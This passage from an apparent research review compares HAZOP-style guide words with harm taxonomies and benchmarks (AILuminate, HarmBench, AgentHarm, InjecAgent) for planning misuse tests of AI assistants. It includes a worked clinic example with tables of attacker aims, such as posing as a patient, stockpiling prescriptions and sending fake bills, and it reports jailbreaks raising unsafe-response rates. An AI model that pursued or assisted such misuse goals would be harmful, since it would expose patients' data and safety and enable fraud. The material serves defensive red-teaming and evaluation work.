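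The direct proposal to bring safety methods to language models has even less evidence. Gutfraind and Bier match more than 100 strategies from nuclear engineering, medicine and other fields to AI risks. They mention HAZOP briefly and catalogue it under formal workflows rather than strategies against adversaries. Their evidence is an earlier project on reducing false statements by a language model, in which reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the problem. Gutfraind and Bier acknowledge that this project did not consider adversaries, and their paper doesn't test whether HAZOP finds attacks.

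The security studies therefore support trying guide words to find misuse, but not relying on them to find every attack. The web shop example is good evidence that they can lead a team from an ordinary function to an attacker's goal, especially if the team treats the user's intent as an attribute. None of these studies measured how many such goals a guide-word analysis finds, or compared it with a harm taxonomy on the same system. The STRIDE results also suggest that a team may not work through a long set of prompts thoroughly, even when the prompts are good.

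## How much do fixed harm taxonomies leave out?

Published studies measure the gaps in harm taxonomies only indirectly, by comparing them with one another or with reports of real incidents. Neither comparison shows what share of possible misuses a taxonomy covers. Together they suggest that most reported harms fit under broad headings, and that more of the gaps are in the test objectives under those headings.

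### How a list of harms becomes a list of tests

A taxonomy's categories can come from law, company policy, expert judgement, earlier research or past incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) compares the methods behind several taxonomies. One group of researchers reviewed 172 publications, while another worked from 321 privacy incidents.

AILuminate relies mainly on expert judgement. It is a benchmark, or standard test, from MLCommons, a non-profit association for the AI industry. According to *RealHarm* (2025), MLCommons arrived at its categories by reviewing existing taxonomies and interviewing experts. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe the twelve categories that resulted:

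- physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons;
- nonphysical hazards: intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy;
- contextual hazards, which matter only in some applications: sexual content and specialized advice.

Each category has a definition that separates acceptable from unacceptable responses. For instance, a chatbot may describe fraud but must not enable, encourage or endorse it. MLCommons then paid three suppliers to write prompts that try to draw out unacceptable responses. Each category has 1,000 prompts in a practice set for developers and another 1,000 in a confidential set for official grading. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright for something harmful, and others a user who knows a little about AI safety and offers a misleading excuse.

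*RealHarm* reports that AIR-Bench was built by extracting 314 risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, then generating about 6,000 prompts from them.

Two other widely used lists come from academic researchers. HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) compares attack methods on a fixed set of harmful behaviours. AgentHarm (Andriushchenko et al., 2024) concerns agents, meaning models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) describes AgentHarm as a test of whether agents refuse harmful multi-step tasks while remaining able to do harmless ones.

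| List | Origin of the categories | Categories | Test items | Average per category | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Existing taxonomies and expert interviews | 12 | 24,000 prompts | 2,000 | Prompts from 2025; the 2026 assessment standard (v1.4) keeps the categories |
| AIR-Bench | Regulations and company policies | 314 | About 6,000 prompts | 19 | 2024 release |
| HarmBench | Researchers' selection of behaviours that break laws or norms | 7 | 510 behaviours | 73 | 2024 release |
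| AgentHarm | Researchers' selection of malicious tasks for agents | 11 | 110 tasks | 10 | 2024 release |

A HarmBench behaviour or an AgentHarm task is close to a test objective because it states an outcome the tester wants. But AILuminate's 24,000 prompts represent fewer distinct objectives, because its suppliers could write some prompts as variants of others.

### What fixed lists do well

A fixed list lets people compare one system with another, or with its own earlier versions. MLCommons grades a system "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unacceptable responses as a reference system, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. These ratios would mean little if each system had faced different objectives. MLCommons (2026) suggests that organisations refer to the results when they assess suppliers. A shop choosing between two chatbots could hardly compare them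 using two private red-teaming reports.

Fixed objectives also let testers isolate the effect of an attack method. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent the same 264 harmful requests to eight models, first unmodified and then rewritten with known jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards). The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Because the underlying requests were the same, the rise could not have come from testers asking for easier or milder things the second time.

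A fixed list also keeps severe harms in the test when they have caused no recent failures. In the same benchmark, models rarely gave unsafe responses to ordinary requests about child sexual exploitation or indiscriminate weapons, but did so more often under attack. A team that chose its objectives from earlier failures might have dropped both categories. MLCommons tested them because its design required 24 requests in every category.

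For legal compliance, a list of harms can be complete. A regulation is finite, so a compliance officer can check that each prohibition has a category and each category has a test, and can see which tests to revise if the regulation changes. A HAZOP of the same system wouldn't give this assurance, because it derives deviations from the system's design rather than from the law.

The best argument for fixed lists is that they can include harms unrelated to a system's designed function. The shop's refund assistant probably runs on a general-purpose language model, which may be able to answer some chemistry questions. A customer could ask it about nerve agents, but nothing in the design intent of "refund an eligible order" would lead a team to that request. The guide word OTHER THAN, applied to the customer's purpose, covers the request in principle, but a team focused on parcels may never think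 of it. A team working through a list that includes "indiscriminate weapons" has to check.

### Comparing taxonomies with one another

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks extracted from existing taxonomies and frameworks. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,725 risks from 74 documents into 24 subdomains. The average framework covered eight of the 24 subdomains, the narrowest covered one, and the broadest covered 20.

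These figures include the fourth version of the database, which added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). Average coverage has barely changed since an earlier version with 23 subdomains, when MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, reported an average of 34%. The best framework then covered 70%, compared with 83% (20 of 24) now. The average would change slowly in any case because the older frameworks remain in the database.

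Only three of the 24 subdomains belong to the domain for malicious actors and misuse: disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Most of the others concern matters such as job losses, environmental damage and the welfare of AI systems. Low overall coverage therefore doesn't mean that a typical taxonomy misses two thirds of misuse. A taxonomy that covered only the three misuse subdomains would score 12.5%, yet it might suit a misuse tester well. One that covered 20 subdomains could, in principle, omit all three.

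The score can also be too high. Slattery and colleagues adapted an existing taxonomy until it could hold the risks they had extracted, so a harm that appears in none of the 74 documents has no subdomain, and omitting it doesn't lower a framework's score. The subdomains are also broad. One covers fraud, plagiarism, blackmail and humiliating sexual images, so a framework that mentioned only plagiarism would still count as covering that subdomain.

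The comparison shows that anyone who uses a single framework is limited to the risks it covers, and that new kinds of risk are the most likely to be missing. Risks from interactions between AI systems appear in 7% of the frameworks. Slattery and colleagues note that most frameworks still focus on language models and pay less attention to agents.

### Comparing taxonomies with real incidents

Incident reports are a more independent check, because people can report a harm even if no taxonomy includes it. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, describes a concern among researchers that taxonomies derived from regulation or theory may miss how systems fail in actual use.

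The largest check on agents appears to contradict this. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 records of publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and sorted them into OWASP's top ten risks for agent applications. They judged 36 records to be outside the list's scope, mostly errors of perception or planning by systems that don't use generative AI. The other 451 all fitted at least one category.

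A perfect fit may only show that a taxonomy's categories are vague. A taxonomy with the single category "harm" would fit every reported incident but give testers no specific harm to test for. OWASP's categories include "tool misuse and exploitation" and "rogue agents", which are broad enough to cover many kinds of incident. Kumar and colleagues also wrote sorting rules for these particular records and used those rules alone to categorize 175 of them.

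The same 487 records fitted another classification much less well. Kumar and colleagues also recorded how each event began, using seven named routes (such as misuse, or malicious instructions hidden in a document) and an eighth called "other". They put 113 events, or 23%, under "other". These routes are closer to attack methods than to harms, so the 23% doesn't measure missing harm categories, but it does show how much the share of misfits depends on the classification.

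Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed children or could have done so, starting with categories from taxonomies made for adults. They kept most of the broad categories, but some cases would not fit the narrower harm types under them "without loss", so they added types such as sexualization, sexual exploitation, compulsive use and dependency on a chatbot. Checking only the broad categories would have revealed few problems with the original taxonomies.

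Jiao and colleagues could not assign any category of harm to an individual in 112 of the incidents (8.4%) because the published reports lacked detail. A better taxonomy wouldn't reduce this figure, so it doesn't measure what a taxonomy leaves out.

The category an incident is put in also depends on who sorts it. The two annotators' agreement about harm categories on a sample of 150 incidents was 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The usual convention is to draw only tentative conclusions from a score between 0.67 and 0.80.

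Incident collections have the same weakness as the accident reports engineers use to check a HAZOP, since they contain only what has happened and become public. Their contents also depend on who publishes. In 336 of Kumar and colleagues' records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 75 of those came mainly from one website. Only 81 of the 336 involved actual harm, while most of the rest were demonstrations or disclosures of weaknesses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that definitions of an incident differ on whether harm that could have happened counts. It adds that the AI Incident Database, one of the main public collections, hosts several taxonomies, with none chosen as the standard.

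Misuse is especially likely to be under-reported. A fraudster whose chatbot writes convincing letters has no reason to tell anyone, and the victims may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

### Categories with the wrong objectives, or none

A harm can go untested because no category covers it, or because a category covers it but none of the objectives in that category tests for it. The makers of the taxonomy need to add a category to fix the first gap and write better objectives to fix the second, which is harder to notice because the harm appears to be covered.

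AILuminate could miss fraud against the refund assistant. It lists fraud among the nonviolent crimes, so a manager reading its categories might assume it covers refund fraud, but the benchmark judges whether a chatbot's response enables, encourages or endorses a crime. A dishonest customer wants £50 rather than advice about fraud. If the assistant paid it with a courteous message containing nothing that an evaluator would object to, it would pass the test even if it lost money this way in every conversation.

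Suppose the shop's staff can think of 20 ways to misuse the assistant. If 18 fall under a heading in a taxonomy but only six match a test objective, the taxonomy covers 90% of the misuses by category and 30% by objective. Testers need the second figure, but comparisons of frameworks or incidents usually give something closer to the first.

One of Jiao and colleagues' cases involves a similar gap. In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images. AILuminate has categories for child sexual exploitation and for sharing intimate content without consent, but its safety tests cover only text prompts and responses, so they could not show whether an image app would generate such images.

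Some categories have very few relevant objectives. AILuminate's definition of nonviolent crimes lists six groups: personal, financial, property, drug, weapons and cyber crimes. The jailbreak benchmark has 24 requests for the whole category, or four per group if they were spread evenly. Financial crime includes fraud, scams and money laundering, so each of these would have one or two requests.

Maple and colleagues narrowed those requests further through their selection method. They tried the roughly 12,000 practice prompts on 12 systems and kept those that at least two systems had answered unsafely. In each category they took the 75 that the most systems had answered safely, and two reviewers picked 24 of these, preferring requests that were short, direct and easy to rewrite. These rules are sensible for a study of attack methods, but a set of test objectives chosen this way omits any harm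 that current systems nearly always refuse and tends to leave out schemes that take a page to explain. All 11 of the benchmark's categories remain, but each shrinks from about 1,000 prompts to 24.

A benchmark can also have many test cases but a short list of objectives. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. It pairs each of 17 tools that a user might give the agent with each of 62 attacker goals, so an eighteenth tool would add 62 cases but no new goals.

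Kumar and colleagues mapped InjecAgent's test cases to the 12 kinds of target in their registry. They assigned 434 cases to workplace assistants, 434 to agents that browse the web and 186 to coding agents. They assigned none to the other nine kinds, which include consumer chatbots, stored memory and groups of agents working together. Their employer sells agent-security products, so it benefits when existing tests look inadequate, but the mapping is simple enough for others to check.

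These examples come from different benchmarks, so they can't be combined into a rate, but they fit Jiao and colleagues' finding that broad categories hold up better than the detail beneath them. Thin or badly matched objectives are probably a bigger problem than missing categories for harms that people already recognise. Comparisons with existing taxonomies or past incidents can't show which problem is more common for harms that nobody has recognised yet.

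### Does a more specific objective find more?

The obvious way to fix a thin category is to write narrower objectives. The 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues on red-teaming instructions tested part of this idea by describing each kind of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest level named only "physical harm", the middle level named loss of life, and the narrowest also named instructions for making the poison ricin.

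The five original sets of instructions came from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. The attacking model refined its prompts against each target. Another model scored every response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. Technical failures reduced the 22,500 attacks to 20,812 for analysis.

| Kind of harm | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
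|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Narrower instructions lowered the success rate for two of the three kinds of harm. For autonomy, the rate on one of the smaller targets, Mistral-7B-v0.1, fell from 23.8% with broad instructions to 9.7% with narrow ones. Feffer and colleagues suggest that narrower instructions left the attacker less room to search. For physical harm on GLM-5.2, the largest target, the rate fell from 13.9% with broad instructions to about 5% at both narrower levels. In this case, they think naming a severe harm triggers refusals that broader requests avoid.

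Broad requests may also be milder. If so, a 13.9% success rate for "physical harm" is little evidence of whether the model would help someone make ricin, and a tester who tested only that heading would get a higher score but learn less about the worst outcome. The experiment counted successful attacks, not distinct harms, so it also gives no reason to think that vague objectives cover more harms.

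Attack success also varied with other features of the instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of the target behaviour and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was 15.1% with explicit definitions of harm and 18.7% without them. Short and long instructions both had higher success rates than those of medium length. Taxonomies consist largely of definitions, so the result for definitions counts against them, but only weakly. Each of the five original sets of instructions either had definitions or lacked them, so some other difference between the sets could explain the gap.

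The same patterns appeared when the researchers repeated the work with a more capable commercial model as attacker and as target. Even so, their statistical model, which included the choice of target, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in results. The testers were AI models, and human testers might respond differently to the same instructions.

Feffer and colleagues reviewed earlier exercises and found 13 ways in which the instructions differ, including their length and the expertise required of testers. Two exercises that test the same system for the same kind of harm may differ in almost all of these ways, so two teams can use the same taxonomy and still get results that aren't comparable. AILuminate avoids this problem by fixing the prompts as well as the categories, but it therefore tests every system with the same requests, whatever the system is used for.

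## What do guide words produce when applied to an AI assistant?

A HAZOP team would start from what a clinic wants its assistant to do, whereas a general benchmark would test the assistant with much the same requests as it would a shop's. Suppose a clinic's assistant has five functions: checking callers' identities, reading records, answering questions about medicines, requesting repeat prescriptions and sending messages to patients.

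Developers already test models for similar work. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gave ten language models 15 tools for handling appointments, prescriptions, video consultations and patient profiles, and had each model deal with simulated patients in 1,200 scenarios. The models often acted on an administrative request before asking about symptoms. Pass rates for judging how urgently a patient needed care ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. Vatanparvar and colleagues criticize benchmarks for usually testing safety as refusal of harmful requests, which wouldn't reveal this failure. Their simulated patients had no bad intentions, but the same problem affects misuse tests, because an assistant can cause harm by using a tool exactly as designed.

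### Stating the design intent

The team first writes down what each function should do and within what limits. Here every function has the same four attributes: a person, some content, an amount and a time.

| Function | Design intent | Person | Content | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check identity | Before opening a record, match the caller to one patient by date of birth and a code sent to the phone on file, within three tries | Caller who passes | Proof accepted | Number of tries | Before the record opens |
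| Read records | During the conversation, read the parts of that one patient's record that the request needs | Patient whose record it is | Parts read | Number of records | During the conversation |
| Answer questions about medicines | After reading the patient's list of medicines, explain how to take them, in no more detail than the printed leaflet | Person who will take the medicine | Subject of the answer | Level of detail | After reading the list |
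| Request repeat prescriptions | Ask a doctor to approve a month's supply of a medicine on the repeat list, for the patient to collect, at most seven days before the last supply runs out | Person who collects | Medicine requested | Size of the supply | Within the last seven days |
| Message patients | On the day it falls due, send one notice about an appointment or prescription to the patient concerned | Recipient | Text of the notice | Number of messages | Day it falls due |

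The limits matter as much as the functions, because the team would have no standard for calling a request early if nobody had written down the seven days. *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services* applies guide words to the path patients take through an emergency department. It warns that strict deviation analysis usually needs a well-defined model of the system, and that clinics don't always document their services that way.

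### From 220 candidates to 75

Applying the eleven guide words to five functions with four attributes each gives 5 × 4 × 11 = 220 candidate deviations. The functions share the same attributes, so the team can screen all the deviations in one matrix.

| Attribute | Guide words kept | Why the others go |
|---|---|---|
| Person | NO, AS WELL AS, REVERSE, OTHER THAN | MORE repeats AS WELL AS, and LESS than one person repeats NO. PART OF a person makes no sense. The four time words belong under time. |
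| Content | NO, AS WELL AS, PART OF, REVERSE, OTHER THAN | MORE and LESS belong under amount, and the time words under time. |
| Amount | MORE, LESS | NO repeats NO content. PART OF, AS WELL AS and OTHER THAN repeat LESS or MORE. A negative amount (REVERSE) makes no sense, and the time words belong under time. |
| Time | EARLY, LATE, BEFORE, AFTER | The other seven repeat one of these, repeat a pair kept above or make no sense. |

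This leaves 4 + 5 + 2 + 4 = 15 deviations for each function, or 75 in all. Many of the 145 discarded pairs had a meaning, but another pair already covered it. For example, Guiochet keeps AS WELL AS for message timing, where it means that a message goes out at the right time and again at a wrong one. For prescriptions, this would be a second supply in the same month, which the matrix covers under MORE. A team that discarded both pairs would lose a valuable test objective.

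*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safeguard against such losses in a tool for the related method STPA. The software creates a slot for every combination of a controller, an action and a type of error. A language model must fill each slot with either a specific unsafe action or a reason why the combination does not apply, so it can't skip one silently. The clinic could similarly require a reason for each of its 145 discarded pairs, though this would not ensure that the reasons were good.

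The team then asks who would want each of the 75 deviations to happen. Some are serious hazards that nobody would cause on purpose. One example is PART OF applied to the content of an answer, meaning that the assistant gives only some of it. Ellis, Hazel and colleagues (2026), in *When Patients Cut In*, measured something very close to this in models for voice assistants that phone people after cataract surgery. Simulated patients asked about sensitivity to light and then changed the subject halfway through the answer. All four models failed to give the full advice in 30 out of 30 conversations. Without the interruption, three of the models never failed and the fourth failed four times.

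This was a worst case, since only 3 of the 27 overlaps that Ellis and colleagues found in real calls were such abrupt interruptions. A patient gains nothing by missing safety advice, so a misuse tester would pass this deviation on to whoever tests for accidents.

Other deviations look more serious once the team considers intent. An appointment notice that never arrives is usually a nuisance, but an abusive partner might want the patient to miss the appointment.

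### Ten test objectives

The team turns a deviation into a test objective by adding an actor who would want the deviation and an outcome that shows whether the actor succeeded. The table lists test objectives for ten of the 75 deviations.

| Function | Attribute | Guide word | Deviation | Actor's aim | Success criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check identity | Person | OTHER THAN | Someone else passes as the patient | A former partner wants to read the patient's record | The assistant opens the record for the former partner |
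| Check identity | Time | AFTER | The check comes after the assistant has already disclosed something | A journalist wants to know whether a politician attends the clinic | The assistant confirms it before anyone passes the check |
| Read records | Content | AS WELL AS | The assistant also reads parts that the request doesn't need | A relative with permission to manage appointments wants to see psychiatric notes | Any detail from the notes reaches the relative |
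| Read records | Amount | MORE | The assistant reads several patients' records | A thief wants patients' details to sell | Details of at least two other patients reach the thief |
| Answer questions about medicines | Person | OTHER THAN | The medicine is for someone other than the patient | A carer wants to sedate a resident for convenience | A pharmacist judges that the answer would help the carer do so |
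| Request repeat prescriptions | Time | EARLY | The assistant requests a refill before it is due | A patient wants to stockpile a medicine | A request enters the doctor's queue more than seven days before the last supply runs out |
| Request repeat prescriptions | Person | OTHER THAN | Someone else collects the medicine | A housemate wants the patient's painkillers | The request names the housemate as collector without the patient's consent |
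| Request repeat prescriptions | Content | REVERSE | The assistant cancels a request instead of making one | An abusive partner wants the patient to go without medicine | A valid request leaves the queue without the patient's consent |
| Message patients | Person | OTHER THAN | The notice goes to someone other than the patient | An employer wants to learn about a worker's treatment | The notice reaches the employer |
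| Message patients | Content | OTHER THAN | The message contains something other than a clinic notice | A fraudster wants patients to pay a false bill | The false bill reaches a test patient's phone under the clinic's name |

The guide words produced deviations but did not identify who might cause them or why. EARLY leads directly to a premature refill, but somebody still had to think of stockpiling as a motive. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which uses SHARD, a version of HAZOP for software, likewise warns that the analysis depends on how creatively analysts apply the guide words.

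The success criterion for the early refill is that the request reaches the doctor's queue, because the assistant can only make a request and the doctor might still refuse it. If the clinic wanted to test its whole service, the criterion would be that the pharmacy hands over the medicine early.

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) recommends that each test case specify the attacker's capability, the system's initial state, the input, the expected and observed behaviour, and the objective that the behaviour violates. For the early refill, the attacker could be a genuine patient who has passed the identity check, and the initial state could be a record showing that the pharmacy issued a month's supply three days ago. The tester needs that date to tell whether a request is early. The tester may also have to repeat the attempt, because the assistant's responses may vary.

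### The same assistant under a harm taxonomy

A tester could instead start from a general list of harm categories. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) uses eleven, which it describes as covering every type of harm discussed in the literature. A tester who wrote one objective per category for the clinic might produce the following objectives.

| Category | Objective for the clinic's assistant | Closest guide-word objective |
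|---|---|---|
| Harassment and discrimination | A user gets abusive text about a nurse | None |
| Malware and hacking | A user gets working malicious software | None |
| Physical harm | A user gets advice on harming someone with a medicine | The carer who wants to sedate a resident |
| Economic harm | A user gets a plan for a pyramid scheme | None |
| Fraud and deception | A user gets a letter that imitates the clinic and asks for money | The false bill |
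| Disinformation | A user gets a false story about a vaccine, ready to post | None |
| Sexual content | A user gets sexually explicit text | None |
| Privacy | A user gets another patient's details | The former partner and the thief |
| Expert advice | A user gets a treatment plan that only a doctor should give | None |
| Government decision-making | A user gets a ranking of which benefit claimants to reject | None |
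| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A user gets help making a nerve agent | None |

Eight of the eleven objectives have no counterpart among the ten from the guide words. Six of those ten have no close counterpart among the eleven: the politician's attendance, the psychiatric notes, the early refill, the housemate, the cancelled prescription and the notice to the employer.

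A tester who knew the clinic well could have written most of those six under "privacy", "fraud" or "physical harm". Likewise, the guide word OTHER THAN, applied to the subject of an answer, covers nerve agents. The lists differ mainly in that the taxonomy first brings to mind mostly text the assistant might produce, while the guide words first bring to mind actions it might take with records, prescriptions and messages. Objectives that seem to match across the lists can also differ. The fraudulent letter is only text, but the false bill goes out to patients under the clinic's name, so an assistant could pass one test and fail the other.

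Both lists omit the case of a patient who registers at two clinics and gets a month's supply from each. Each clinic's assistant requests the right medicine, in the right amount, on the right day. Neither departs from its design intent or writes anything a judge would object to. Someone would have to consider both clinics together to find this objective.

Both also omit misuse by staff. A manager could search stored conversations to find out which employees are receiving treatment, but storing conversations is not one of the five functions, and the objective under "privacy" covers only what a user gets from the assistant.

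This example illustrates the two procedures but doesn't measure how well either works. The clinic and its misuses are invented, so adding a few rows could make either list look better. The count of 75 remaining deviations is no more informative, because it depends on the choice of attributes.

### Choosing among combinations

Some misuse requires two deviations. For example, a housemate may have to pass as the patient and also collect the medicine. But checking every pair is expensive:

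220 × 219 / 2 = 24,090 pairs

At one minute per pair, that would take about 400 hours. Screening out the repeated and meaningless deviations first would cut this to about 46 hours, since the remaining 75 deviations make only 2,775 pairs.

The team can reduce the number further by looking for shared access, meaning pairs in which one function enables another. In the clinic, the identity check enables records access and prescription requests, the records inform answers and prescription requests, and a prescription triggers a message. With 15 deviations at each end, each of these five links has 15 × 15 = 225 pairs, for a total of 1,125.

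*X-AgentRed* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents on a much larger scale. A model reads the descriptions of 914 tools to work out what each one does and what must be true before it can run. The resulting network has 29,367 links between tools, about 3.5% of the 834,482 possible. To build a test scenario, the program starts from a tool that could cause a chosen harm and works backwards along the links.

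The clinic's team could also choose which pairs of deviations to discuss by severity. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* describes applying five guide words at each of 20 points in a robot's operation and rating all 100 entries on a scale from "no hazard" through "user annoyance" to "high". If the clinic's team rated three deviations of each function as severe and paired only those across the five links, it would have 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 pairs, which it could discuss in a morning.

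However, this filter discards pairs whose parts are dangerous only together. For example, one stray notice might reveal the time of a patient's appointment and another the clinic branch. Either might seem minor, but together they would let a violent former partner find the patient. Rating the outcome of a pair is therefore safer than rating its parts, which in practice means starting from the worst outcomes and working backwards.

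The team may also want to rank objectives by how likely an attacker is to succeed. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study that starts from attackers' goals, bases each likelihood score on the most plausible path to the goal rather than an average across all paths. This suits deliberate misuse because a patient who wants an early refill, like the customer cheating the refund assistant, will take the route most likely to work and switch to another if the clinic closes it.

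### Published analyses of AI systems

Published guide-word analyses of AI systems mostly concern accidents. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) studied an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and image-recognition software to find a dock. They found the whole system too complex for an ordinary HAZOP, so they divided it into three levels: the vehicle, the process of developing its machine-learning model, and the layers inside that model.

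At the first level, the guide word NO describes a failure to act on the camera's data, which could send the vehicle on an erratic course. One remedy is a backup guidance system that uses sound. At the second level, people might label the training images wrongly, which would make the model less accurate. At the third, unsuitable settings inside the model could lose information from an image. A team that examined only the vehicle might record "misclassification" as a cause without asking what led to it.

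Qi and colleagues also added guide words, including PERTURBED for data that an outside attacker has altered. Applying it to the training data suggests data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the examples a model learns from. This is an attack method and doesn't specify the attacker's aim. The attacker might want the vehicle to hit the dock, miss it or enter the wrong one, and each aim would need its own test objective. Applying the ordinary guide word OTHER THAN to the destination comes closer to producing a test objective.

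The method is meant to cover all potential hazards, but Qi and colleagues apply it to one vehicle without a reference list of hazards to compare against, so its completeness is unknown. They acknowledge that choosing guide words is subjective and that experts may use different ones for the same cause.

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) starts from a taxonomy instead. Its example is an assistant that answers questions about using a clinical research platform. The six categories, each with its own kinds of test, are factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability when the system changes, and adversarial use or misuse. For privacy, testers plant made-up names and record numbers in the assistant's documents and check whether they turn up where they shouldn't.

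One of these categories, out-of-scope advice, already depends on the system's function. If diagnosis is beyond what the assistant is for, a request for one becomes a test even if the diagnosis would be correct. The misuse category is less helpful for choosing objectives, because Zhou defines it by how someone exploits the system, with examples such as jailbreak prompts and commands hidden in logs. A clinic that followed this category would try to manipulate its assistant but would have no particular reason to test for early refills.

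Zhou also recommends repeating a fixed set of important tests whenever the model, its instructions or its documents change. The clinic could do this with objectives from either list, since an assistant that refuses early refills today may accept them after an update.

### Microsoft's experience

The best-known practical argument for starting with the system's function comes from Microsoft, whose AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from this work, the first of which is to understand what a system can do and where people use it.

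Their procedure runs in the opposite direction from HAZOP. A HAZOP team at the clinic would apply REVERSE to the prescription function and discover that a patient could be left without medicine, whereas Microsoft's testers would start with that outcome and ask how someone could bring it about. Both could end with the same objective. But Bullwinkel and colleagues give no rule for listing the impacts and say that anticipating them is often difficult, so guide words could help with that step.

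Red teaming and benchmarking serve different purposes, but red team findings can be used in new benchmarks. For instance, if several clinics found that their assistants accepted early refills, someone could make early refills a standard test for prescription assistants.

The team also warns against testing only the model. In one operation, an outdated component in a video-processing application could have given an attacker access to internal resources. A guide-word analysis of the function "process the user's video" would probably have missed the flaw unless the team's description of the system included that component.

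These lessons rest on broad experience, but Microsoft didn't compare teams that started from the system with teams that started from a list.

### The nearest comparison

No published study appears to have compared guide words with a harm taxonomy on the same AI system. The closest experiment compared guide words with unaided review of ordinary software. In *HAZOP-based identification of events in use cases*, Jurkiewicz, Nawrocki and colleagues (2015) gave students and professionals a specification with 156 steps and an hour to list events that could disrupt them, such as a payment with an expired credit card. Half the participants worked in any way they liked, while the others combined the eleven guide words with three attributes: data going in or out, stored data, and time.

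| Participants | Method | Number of people | Average share of events found | Steps per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Unaided | 9 | 17% | 2.23 |
| Students | Guide words | 9 | 26% | 0.64 |
| Professionals | Unaided | 32 | 15% | 1.77 |
| Professionals | Guide words | 32 | 19% | 1.04 |

Guide words raised the share in both groups, but the share covers only the steps each person reached. Multiplying each person's speed by their share roughly estimates how many events they found in the hour, assuming events were spread evenly across the steps. By that estimate, unaided professionals found about 1.4 times as many events as professionals using guide words, and unaided students found nearly three times as many as students using them.

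The result therefore depends on how much time a team has. Five of the nine unaided students got through essentially the whole specification, so among the students, extra time would mainly have helped those using guide words. A clinic with five functions probably has time to go through all of them slowly, so the higher share matters more than the lower speed. But on average, no group found more than about a quarter of the events on the reference list, which contained only events that the participants themselves had found.

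The experiment also left out much of what a misuse tester would look for. Jurkiewicz and colleagues excluded authorization problems, because software designers specify those separately. They also excluded events in which the user wants to do something other than what the step describes, because participants could have invented any number of them.

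## What if an AI system has no single intended function?

Jurkiewicz and colleagues studied ordinary software, so they could leave out users whose purpose differed from the one in the specification. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot can't leave them out, because people use the same model to draft contracts, fix programs and ask about illnesses, and nobody can list everything they will want from it. The clinic's team could write down what its assistant was for and look for departures from that, but the developer of a general-purpose model has only a very broad design intent, such as "help the user".

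### A letter with nothing wrong in it

Suppose a fraudster gives a chatbot their own bank details and asks for a polite letter reminding a customer to pay an overdue bill. The bill doesn't exist, but the chatbot writes a clear letter of the right length.

A HAZOP team might take "write the letter that the user asks for" as the design intent. The guide words would then lead the team to consider a missing letter (NO), an incomplete letter (PART OF) or a letter in the wrong language (OTHER THAN). All of these failures would hinder a fraudster. The team would miss a complete, correct letter written for fraud, because it meets the design intent.

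The methanol plant's charging pump also worked as designed, but engineers could fix the problem by changing the pump's settings. A developer can't stop a chatbot from writing payment reminders without failing the many businesses that need them.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI developers often treat a system as safe if it does what people intended, whereas safety engineers also look for harm that comes from the intent itself. Khlaaf also argues that nobody has defined the conditions in which general-purpose models are meant to operate, and that the number of possible applications makes their risks "intractable" to evaluate. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf would therefore define the operating conditions first, then assess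 the risks of each intended use separately.

Khlaaf's remedy helps the clinic or the shop more than it helps the company that trains the model, because one system can't represent all of law or finance, and fraud isn't an intended use in any field. The amount of work may not be the main obstacle. Khlaaf's sample list has 17 fields of application. If a single system as small as the clinic's assistant could represent each field, a HAZOP would have 17 × 220 = 3,740 candidate deviations, less than twice as many as a plant with 50 nodes.

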